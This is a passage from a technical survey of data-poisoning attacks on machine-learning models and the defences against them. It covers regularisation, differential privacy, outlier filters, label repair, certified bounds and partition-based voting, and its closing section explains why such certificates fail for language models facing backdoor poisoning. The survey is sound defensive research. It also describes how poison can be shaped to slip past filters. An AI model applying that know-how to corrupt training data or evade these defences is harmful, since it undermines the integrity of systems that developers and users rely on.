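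Neural networks gained even more from regularisation. In *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) trained a network with two hidden layers to tell dogs from fish. With almost no regularisation, its error reached 12% when poison made up 16.6% of the training set. With regularisation tuned for each layer, the error rose only moderately and levelled off once poison made up about 10% of the training set.

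This protection requires data that the attacker can't alter. A larger trusted set isn't always better, because the attacker in these tests also saw it and could use it to design the poison. The tests used gradient-based attacks, so stronger attacks may exist. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that a stronger penalty sometimes seemed to make outlier filters less effective in earlier work by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang.

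The attacker's aim matters too. These attacks all tried to raise overall error. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) studied attackers who want an error on one known test input. They found that neither a squared penalty nor dropout (switching off random inputs during training) helped against them.

### How does differential privacy limit an attacker?

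Differential privacy guarantees that no single training example has much influence on the result. Researchers developed it to protect personal data, and it requires the learner to add random noise. A learner M is differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D̃ that differ in one item, and for any set S of models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}}\,\Pr[M(\tilde D)\in S]$$

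The privacy parameter ε_DP has nothing to do with the poisoning ratio ε. The smaller it is, the less one item can matter.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove that this also limits poisoning. Let J(D) be the attacker's expected cost, such as the expected squared distance between the learned model and the target. Changing one item can lower the probability that the cost exceeds any given amount by a factor of at most e^(ε_DP). The expected cost is the integral of these probabilities, so it can fall by at most the same factor. After k changes,

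$$J(\tilde D)\ \ge\ e^{-k\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}}J(D)$$

To divide the cost by τ, the attacker must therefore change at least

$$k\ \ge\ \left\lceil\frac{\log\tau}{\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}}\right\rceil$$

items. With ε_DP = 0.1, dividing the cost by ten takes at least 24 changes. With ε_DP = 1, the bound is only 3. Neither number depends on the size of the training set. For an attacker who wants to maximise a loss, k changes can multiply the expected loss by at most e^(kε_DP).

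A looser definition adds a small constant δ to the right side of the first inequality and gives weaker protection. Suppose the attacker's cost is at most 1 and is 0.5 on clean data. With ε_DP = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the bound no longer rules out a cost of zero once the attacker can change 86 items, whereas under the strict definition no number of changes can bring the cost to zero.

The noise makes the model less accurate. Suppose a learner averages N numbers between 0 and 1. Changing one number moves the average by at most 1/N, and a standard way to make the result private is to add noise with an average size of 1/(Nε_DP). With 1,000 numbers and ε_DP = 0.1, that is 0.01. Now suppose the learner must ensure that an attacker has to change at least k numbers to divide the attacker's cost by e, or about 2.7. This requires ε_DP = 1/k, which makes the average size of the noise k/N. Changing k numbers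 could move the average by at most the same amount, so in this example the protection reduces accuracy about as much as the attack would.

Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners directly. In one experiment, with 317 synthetic examples and ε_DP = 0.1, the attacker tried to steer the learner to a chosen target model. The expected cost was 3.43 when the attacker changed ten examples and about 1.2 when all of them were changed. The bound is far from tight, since it would allow 317 changes to divide the cost on clean data by more than a trillion. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound is loose because it doesn't take into account how the learner works, or that better attacks exist. The noise must explain part of the gap, because a model that varies at random can't always match the target. In another test, with ε_DP = 1, changing 100 of 1,598 wine records pushed the predicted quality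 of a very poor wine towards the top of the scale.

### Which datasets resist poisoning?

For the comparison at the start of this section, Suya and colleagues ran four attacks, including the KKT attack and the online attack described earlier. The four usually did similar damage to any one dataset, but the damage varied widely between datasets. On photographs of dogs and fish, the error rose by about 9 percentage points. On the Adult census data, the attacks added 3% poison, and none raised the error by more than 3 percentage points.

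The error before an attack is a poor guide to how much the attack can raise it. Removing the 3% of Enron messages closest to the clean decision boundary made the rest easier to classify, but the attacks still raised the error by more than 30 points.

To find out whether some data are inherently resistant, Suya and colleagues worked out the optimal attack on two classes with bell-shaped distributions along a line, and proved upper limits on the damage for more general distributions. For a linear classifier, what matters is how the examples' scores are distributed. Data resist poisoning better when:

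- the average scores of the two classes are far apart;
- the scores within each class have little spread;
- the permitted poisoned examples cover a narrow range of scores.

A small example shows how the first and third properties interact. Suppose an SVM has one feature and no bias term or penalty, with positive examples at x = s and negative ones at x = −s. The attacker adds examples at x = u, the largest permitted value, and labels them negative. While the weight is between −1/u and 1/s, each clean example pulls it up with force s and each poisoned one pulls it down with force u. The attack therefore makes the model misclassify every clean example if the poisoning ratio is above s/u, and fails completely if the ratio is below it. If s = 1, the attacker needs more than one poisoned example for every two clean ones when u = 2, but only slightly more than one for every hundred when u = 100.

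The spread of scores within each class determines how many examples a small shift in the boundary affects. Suppose the two classes have average scores of 1 and −1, and an attack moves the boundary from 0 to 0.5. The overall error rises by 1.1 percentage points if the standard deviation within each class is 0.25, and by 5.7 points if it is 0.5.

Suya and colleagues compared these properties across the benchmark datasets and found that they largely explained which ones the attacks could damage. This suggests that using features that separate the classes better and filtering out extreme inputs could make a dataset safer. But the analysis covers only linear learners and attackers who add examples to raise the overall error. It also measures the rise in percentage points, and a rise of 3 points can multiply a very small initial error several times over. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that the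 ratio of final to initial error may matter more in security applications.

### How much poison can a task tolerate?

A learner is easier to attack when only a few examples distinguish the right rule from a wrong one. Spreadsheet tools that infer a formula from a few completed cells are an extreme case. Suppose a user who wants first names gives two examples, "Ada" from "Ada Lovelace" and "Grace" from "Grace Hopper". If an attacker changes the second output to "Hopper", the rules "take the first word" and "take the second word" each fit one example, and the tool may pick the wrong one.

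*Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (Si and Zhang, 2026) defines the margin between two programs as the number of examples on which they disagree. If the margin is μ and the attacker changes k of those outputs to match the wrong program, the right program fails on k examples and the wrong one on μ − k, so the attacker has to change about μ/2 outputs. On eight tasks with small margins, one well-chosen edit always produced a wrong program, while random typos did so in 10.3% of trials. No deterministic tool can avoid this problem. If the examples for two programs differ in at most 2k outputs, an attacker who can change k of them can turn either set into the same corrupted set, and the tool will be wrong in one of the two cases.

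Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict the label of a particular test input reliably. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that no learner trained on N examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones for that input. Beyond that, an attacker who can both add and remove examples can make the prediction no better than a guess. With N = 50,000 and n = 500, the tolerance is on the order of 100 examples, though the conjecture leaves the constant factor open.

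The supporting argument compares two possible worlds that require different predictions for the test input. Let δ be the total variation distance between their data distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. Wang and colleagues prove two facts:

1. With n clean examples, the probability that a learner gives a particular answer can differ between the two worlds by at most nδ. A difference of τ therefore requires at least τ/δ examples.
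2. An attacker can make N examples from the first world look exactly like a sample from the second by replacing δN of them on average.

A task with a smaller δ is harder to learn and easier to poison. If δ = 0.002, for example, a learner needs at least 250 examples for a difference of one half, and an attacker can disguise 50,000 examples by replacing about 100 of them.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture in three cases. In the first, the inputs fall into k obvious groups and the learner only has to match each group to one of k labels. This takes on the order of k clean examples, and changing about N/k of the N training examples is enough to defeat any learner. In the second, the learner must memorise unrelated labels for m equally common inputs, and m takes the place of k. In the third, each class has a bell-shaped distribution that spreads equally in all directions. The proofs exclude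 learners that ignore their training data, such as one that always answers "cat", because poisoning can't change their predictions.

The argument from two worlds is weaker when labels are noisy, because the first fact gives only a minimum for n. For example, suppose an input has a positive label 51% of the time. A learner needs about 4,100 examples to identify the more common label with 90% confidence, so with a million examples the tolerance should be about 240 under the conjecture. But a majority vote over all million fails only after the attacker flips about 10,000 labels. The mismatch grows without limit as the probability approaches 50%, so no single constant can make the conjecture hold for all such tasks.

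Suya and colleagues raise a different objection, that the conjecture can greatly overstate the power of attackers who only add examples and want to raise the overall error. The memorisation case shows why raising the overall error is harder than changing one prediction. With 1,000 inputs and 50,000 training examples, each input appears about 50 times. An attacker can make one input unpredictable by removing its 50 examples, but must remove about 25,000 to make half of all inputs unpredictable. Suya and colleagues also point out that n is usually unknown.

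### What if the attacker knows the test input?

Learning theorists have studied the same kind of attacker over a distribution of test inputs. The attacker sees the training set and a test input, then replaces a share η of the training examples to cause an error on that input. The error rate is the share of test inputs for which the attack succeeds.

Gao and colleagues show that learning remains possible if the number of replaced examples grows more slowly than the training set. One method is to train on a small random sample. If the attacker replaces 100 of a million examples, a random sample of 100 has at most a 1% chance of containing any of them. This works if the attacker can't predict the sample. A vote among many models protects the learner even if the attacker can predict it. But if the attacker can replace a fixed share of the data, learning can fail no matter how large the training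 set is.

The error an attacker can cause by corrupting a fixed share η of the training data depends on whether some hypothesis in the class fits the clean data perfectly. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that if one does, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The factor of d appears, for example, when there are d rare inputs with unrelated labels, each making up a share η of the data. The attacker can replace roughly all the examples of whichever one is the test input, so all d inputs are vulnerable, and together they make up a share dη of the test data.

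This agrees with the Lethal Dose Conjecture. Reaching an error of e takes on the order of d/e clean examples, so a tolerance of N/n means a share η = e/d of the data can be poisoned before the error exceeds e. A learner that doesn't have to return a member of the class can achieve the optimal rate without randomness. For learners that must return a linear classifier, Hanneke and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, on the order of d³η.

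Deterministic learners do much worse if no hypothesis fits perfectly. Hanneke and colleagues prove that an attacker can then force any such learner to make about twice as many errors as the best hypothesis in the class. For example, suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts that the next toss will match the majority. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who can alter 1% of the tosses can nearly always reverse the majority. An attacker who also knows the next toss can make the prediction wrong about 98% of the time, while always guessing heads, or always tails, would be wrong only 50% of the time.

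The learner can avoid most of this problem by picking 101 tosses at random and following their majority. On average, the sample contains about one altered toss, which can change the result only if the vote would otherwise have been 51 to 50 against the attacker's preferred side. With a fair coin, that happens about 8% of the time.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, prove that the lowest achievable excess error over the best hypothesis is on the order of √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. Their learner picks a hypothesis at random, and the probability of picking a given hypothesis falls exponentially as its error on the training data rises. This technique comes from differential privacy, and it works in both settings because changing a few examples barely alters the probabilities.

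The lower limit also follows from the coin. A good learner must nearly always predict heads if the probability of heads is ½ + √η, and tails if it is ½ − √η. So somewhere between these two values, shifting the probability of heads by about η must change the learner's probability of predicting heads by at least about √η. The attacker can produce such a shift in either direction. More data doesn't remove this weakness, because for every learner there is a single distribution on which an attacker can force an excess error of this order for infinitely many training-set sizes.

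Chornomaz and colleagues prove that any guarantee a randomized learner can achieve against an attacker who can't see its random choices is also achievable against one who sees them in advance. Seeing the choices doesn't make the learner equivalent to a deterministic one, because the data distribution is fixed before the learner makes them, so the attacker can't pick the distribution that is worst for those choices.

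### How do these limits compare with attacks on real data?

The limits apply to the hardest distribution in each case, and real data may be far easier to defend, as the handwritten 6s and 9s are for a linear classifier. The attacker in these theorems also has unlimited computing power and can design new poison for every test input, so an error rate of 10% doesn't mean that a single poisoned training set would cause errors on 10% of inputs.

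The constants are also too loose for practical estimates. For d = 10 and η = 0.1%, the explicit bounds in Chornomaz and colleagues' paper give a lower bound of 0.3% on the best possible excess error and an upper bound above 100%. The upper bound falls below 100% only when dη is less than about four millionths. Large neural networks have such high VC dimensions that the bounds allow any error, even for small attacks.

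Gao and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network on real data, and found that more accurate models could be more vulnerable to attacks on a known test input. They suggest that complex models fit individual training examples more closely, which makes it easier to change the prediction for one input. This is compatible with the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which is about the limits of the best possible defence, because an accurate learner may fall far short of that defence. For example, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier may be very accurate, but an attacker who knows the test input can usually change its prediction by adding one mislabelled copy of that input, however large the training set is.

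## Can knowing the optimal attack help a defender?

Knowing the optimal attack helps a defender test defences and prove limits on the damage. It is less useful for finding the poison in a particular dataset, because attackers can change their plans once they know where the defender will look.

### Telling reviewers where to look

Using their own attacks as examples, Mei and Zhu proposed in 2015 that human analysts examine the parts of a training set that an optimal attacker would be most likely to change. On the lake record, the attack with the smallest total absolute change altered only the last year, so analysts should check extreme years. The attack on the spam filter raised the frequency of "credit" in legitimate mail, and the attack on the wine classifier raised the alcohol values of good wines. Analysts who knew to check these features might notice such changes.

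To know the optimal attack, a defender would have to guess the attacker's goal and how the attacker measures effort. If effort is measured by squared changes, the attack on the lake record changes each year's count by at most about five days, so no single year stands out. The spam dataset has 57 features, and an attacker could target any of them.

An attacker who expects analysts to check the extreme points can also avoid changing them. In the earlier example with five points on a line, the attack with the least total absolute change moves one end point by 5. If analysts check both end points, the attacker can still flatten the line by raising the label at x = 1 by 10, which doubles the total change.

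Mei and Zhu also argue against defending with robust learning, by which they mean methods that assume clean training data and protect the model against altered test data. A training-set attack breaks that assumption. A robust learner trained on poisoned data would guard against further changes to data that are already wrong, and Mei and Zhu expect the model to be very insensitive because it has to be "doubly robust". Their objection doesn't apply to methods that expect some of the training data to be bad.

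### Outlier filters against attackers who adapt

The simplest method of that kind is to remove unusual examples before training. Koh and colleagues tested five such filters, which remove examples that

- are far from the average of their class;
- are far from that average along the line joining the two class averages;
- have a high loss under a model trained on all the data;
- lie far outside the main directions in which the data vary;
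- are far from their nearest neighbours.

Each filter removed 5% of each class. The filters worked against every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried, but those attacks were not designed to evade filters. Koh and colleagues' own attacks, including the KKT attack, kept the poisoned points within the filters' limits and close together, so that each one had similar points around it. By the two-point theorem, this clustering weakens the attack only slightly.

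They tested each filter separately and counted an attack as successful only if it substantially raised the error under all five. The table shows results for SVMs with 3% poison, using the filter that worked best in each case.

| Dataset | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST 1–7 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

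Some of the filters helped. Without the limit on distance from the class average, an attacker could change the model as much as they liked. The loss-based filter considerably reduced the damage when the victim used a different loss function or training procedure from the one the attacker expected. The filters based on nearest neighbours and on the main directions of variation contributed almost nothing.

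When Koh and colleagues increased the penalty on the model's parameters while filtering by distance, the error after the attack generally rose. They suggest that a heavily penalised model can't fit both the poison and the clean data, so it fits the clean data less well.

### Repairing labels with a few trusted examples

A defender can also use the mathematics of the attack. An attacker looks for the smallest change to the data that produces a harmful model. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) presents a method for finding the smallest change to the labels that makes the model agree with a few examples that an expert has verified.

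Let X and Y be the training inputs and their labels, some of them wrong, and let X̃ and Ỹ be the trusted inputs and labels. The defender looks for new labels Y′:

$$\min_{Y'}\ \text{distance}(Y',Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\theta=A(X,Y'),\quad \hat\theta(\tilde X)=\tilde Y,\quad \hat\theta(X)=Y'$$

θ̂(X) denotes the model's predictions for the inputs X. The last condition requires the model to agree with both the new labels and the trusted ones. Every label that differs between Y and Y′ is a suspected error, which the expert then checks.

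For example, suppose the training inputs are the numbers 1 to 10, and the true rule labels everything from 5 upwards positive. Someone has wrongly labelled 5, 6 and 7 negative, so a hard-margin SVM puts its threshold at 7.5. The defender has one trusted example, 5.2, which is positive. Relabelling only 5 would leave positives and negatives that no threshold can separate. Relabelling only 6 and 7 would move the threshold to 5.5, which still misclassifies 5.2. The smallest repair is to relabel all three, so the defender can find three errors using one trusted example.

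Trying every combination of labels is too slow for real data. For regression, where labels are numbers, Zhang and colleagues let each label change by an amount δᵢ and turn the conditions into penalties:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i\,\ell(\tilde x_i,\tilde y_i,\hat\theta)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i+\delta_i,\hat\theta)+\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\delta_i|$$

The model θ̂ is trained on the changed labels, and cᵢ is the expert's confidence in trusted example i. A larger γ leads to fewer changes. This is a bilevel problem like Mei and Zhu's, and the same gradient through the KKT conditions can be used to find at least a local optimum. The algorithm starts with a large γ and halves it repeatedly, usually flagging more labels each time, until it has flagged as many as the expert is willing to check. Classification works similarly, but with label probabilities in place of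 changes to numeric labels.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues simulated an annotator with poor eyesight by having a neural network label blurred copies of 400 handwritten digits. The network mislabeled 133 of them. With 160 trusted images, the algorithm suggested the right correction for more than half of these errors in fewer than 200 attempts.

A model can also get a trusted example wrong when all the training labels are right. It may be too simple to represent the true rule, have little data near the trusted example, or have fitted noise. The algorithm then flags correct labels, so an expert has to check the flagged labels. These experiments used simulated mistakes rather than attackers who knew about the method. The method would probably miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model classifies ordinary trusted examples correctly.

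### Bounding the damage from every attack

A defence that survives every attack tested may still fail against a better one. A certificate avoids this problem by giving an upper bound on the damage that any attack of a given size can do. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived such a bound for learners that filter their data and then minimise a convex loss.

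Suppose the filter admits only examples in a fixed set F, and the attacker adds εN poisoned examples to N clean ones. The argument has three steps:

1. With enough data and suitable regularisation, the loss on test data is close to the average loss on the clean training data.
2. Losses are never negative, so adding the loss on the poisoned examples gives an upper limit on the clean loss.
3. For any fixed model θ, the poison with the highest total loss consists of copies of the single worst example in F.

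Together these give

$$\max_{D_p\subseteq F}\ \min_{\theta}\ \frac1N L(\theta;D_0\cup D_p)\ \le\ \min_{\theta}\Big[\frac1N L(\theta;D_0)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Big]$$

The left side is the most an attacker can raise the training loss when the learner responds as well as possible. The right side is easier to compute, because any model θ gives a valid upper limit on the left side and the defender only has to find the lowest one.

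The algorithm repeatedly finds the permitted example with the highest loss under the current model, then updates the model to reduce that loss. Together, these examples form an attack. The training loss it achieves falls short of the upper limit by at most the algorithm's average regret, which shrinks as the number of poisoned examples grows.

The limit may still be far above the actual damage. Suppose a learner averages 1,000 clean numbers, all equal to 0, and an attacker adds 30 numbers between −1 and 1. With the loss ½(θ − x)², the limit is 0.015. Fifteen 1s and fifteen −1s reach it because no model fits both groups, but they do no harm because the average stays at 0. The most harmful attack, thirty 1s, raises the clean loss to only about 0.0004. Koh and colleagues later saw a similar effect on Enron. The original min-max attack reached only 10% error against the loss-based filter because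 the model never fitted the poisoned data well. Steering the attack towards decoy parameters raised the error to 23.7%.

On MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish, the model did fit nearly all the poison that could pass the filter, so the limits were informative. Steinhardt and colleagues used filters that knew the true average of each class. Even with 30% poison, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, and the certified limits were 7% and 10%. Their own attack did more damage than label flipping or gradient descent, which seemed to get stuck at local optima. (Mei and Zhu told them that the claim of convexity in the 2015 paper was incorrect.)

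Real defenders have to estimate the class averages from data that may contain poison. An attacker with 30% poison could then shift the averages, and so the limits of the filter, enough to raise the error to 40% on MNIST 1–7 and 22% on Dogfish. With 5% poison or less, both datasets remained certifiably resilient. The IMDB reviews were vulnerable even when the filter used the true averages, with 3% poison raising the error from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant words, which gives attackers more ways to create poison that passes the filter.

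The filters also remove legitimate data when there is no attack. Steinhardt and colleagues describe thresholds tight enough to discard 30% of the data, and their certificate assumes that losing those examples hardly changes the model. Computing the certificate also requires a clean dataset, so they recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

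### A vote among models trained on separate data

A different kind of certificate covers one prediction at a time and works for neural networks. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and classifies each test input by a vote of the models.

A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on that example. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k. Adding or removing one example therefore can't move any other example to a different part. They also fix the order of the data and the random seed within each part, so a model changes only if its own data change.

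One added or removed example thus affects one model and changes at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. The prediction is therefore safe from any attack that adds or removes at most this many examples:

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Here n_c is the number of votes for the winning label c. The half-brackets mean rounding down. Ties go to the smaller label, so the extra 1 applies when c′ is smaller than c.

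Suppose ten models vote on a digit, and ties go to 1. If seven vote for 1 and three for 7, two changes could make the vote five to five, but 1 would still win, so the prediction is safe from two changes. If seven vote for 7 and three for 1, a tie would change the prediction, so it is safe from only one. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new version to another. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so a wrong prediction can have one too.

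On MNIST, at least half of the test images had correct predictions that were safe from more than 500 added or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, the number was nine. The numbers differ because tolerating 500 changes requires at least 1,000 models, and a thousandth of either training set is only 50 or 60 images, enough to learn a fair amount about handwritten digits but very little about photographs. If each model needs n examples, N examples can train N/n models, which can tolerate at most about N/(2n) changes. Apart from the constant, this is the limit in the Lethal Dose Conjecture.

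The guarantees are stronger when the attacker can only flip labels, because every model can then learn from all the images and use labels only from its own part of the data. With this method, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 600 label flips on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean MNIST data was over 93%.

### Gradient Canceling against two defences

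Lu, Kamath and Yu tested a filter and a vote against their own attack in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. The filter, Sever (Diakonikolas et al., 2019), computes each training example's gradient, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, and removes the examples most extreme in that direction. In these tests it removed as many examples as the attacker had added, although a real defender wouldn't know that number.

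The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the attack removed on MNIST. In the clipped version, pixel values had to stay within the range of the clean data.

| Model | Poison | No defence | Sever | Clipped, no defence | Clipped, Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3% | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| Logistic regression | 10% | 63.83 | 59.79 | 26.77 | 25.53 |
| Three-layer network | 3% | 6.10 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
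| Three-layer network | 10% | 9.77 | 7.66 | 5.10 | 4.46 |
| Convolutional network | 3% | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |
| Convolutional network | 10% | 20.10 | 16.55 | 12.50 | 11.32 |

(The paper's main results give 22.97 instead of 22.79 for the first entry.)

Sever prevented between 40% and 50% of the damage when 3% of the training data was poisoned, but much less at 10%. One reason may be that when there are few poisoned examples, each needs a large gradient to help cancel the clean data's gradient, which makes it easier to detect. With more poisoned examples, each can look more ordinary. Clipping also makes the poison look more ordinary, but it weakens the attack about as much as Sever does at 3%, and much more than Sever does at 10%. The comparison doesn't measure how much Sever reduces accuracy on clean data.

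For Deep Partition Aggregation, the attack added 0.8% poison. The next table gives accuracy on MNIST with and without the attack. The accuracy with the attack is the accuracy on clean data minus the reported loss.

| Model | Single model, clean | Single model, attacked | 1,200 parts, clean | 1,200 parts, attacked | 3,000 parts, clean | 3,000 parts, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35 | 84.10 | 91.33 | 86.65 | 89.97 | 85.76 |
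| Three-layer network | 98.04 | 95.79 | 94.65 | 93.36 | 92.37 | 91.20 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13 | 96.36 | 95.53 | 93.87 | 93.15 | 91.63 |

The vote roughly halved the damage to logistic regression and left it more accurate under attack than a single model. For both networks, the defence reduced accuracy more than the attack did. The convolutional network was 96.36% accurate with poison and no defence, but 95.53% accurate with the 1,200-part defence and no poison.

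A defender might still accept that drawback, because the certificate covers every attack of the permitted size, not just Gradient Canceling. But the guarantee is much weaker than these accuracies suggest. For the convolutional network, only 47% of test images had certified predictions with 1,200 parts, and 50% with 3,000. Gradient Canceling also targeted a single model, so an attack designed against the vote might do more damage.

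### Why do large models have only weak certificates?

Recent work tries to get more protection from fewer parts. Counting votes assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) also accounts for how many flipped labels each model can withstand. In the example with seven votes for 1 and three for 7, the attacker must change three votes. If each of the seven models keeps its vote until five of its labels are flipped, the attacker needs 15 flips, so the prediction is safe from 14 instead of two.

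The paper calculates these numbers exactly, in polynomial time, for sufficiently wide neural networks. With robust models, splitting the data into a few parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into very many, and it also reduces the computation needed for training. In some cases, splitting the data didn't achieve all the robustness that the chosen type of network could offer. The method covers only flipped labels, and networks of ordinary width still need certificates of this kind.

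*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the vote to networks of connected items, where an attacker may change labels or connections. Its method assigns each connection to a part according to the features of the two items it joins, so one change still affects only one part.

None of these methods gives a useful guarantee for a large language model. The min-max limit requires a convex loss, since otherwise an attacker might cause training to end at a bad local optimum. Exact certification by mixed-integer programming has handled only tiny linear models.

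Voting is possible in principle but would require far too much data. To certify a prediction against the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, a defender would need at least 501 models that all agreed. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train their largest model among 501 models would leave each with about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for the original. All 501 models would have to run on every input, and the guarantee would not cover an attacker who planted 251 documents.

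A defender could instead start from one pretrained model and divide only the fine-tuning data. Each model would then be much more capable, but the certificate wouldn't cover poison in the pretraining data, which could affect every vote.
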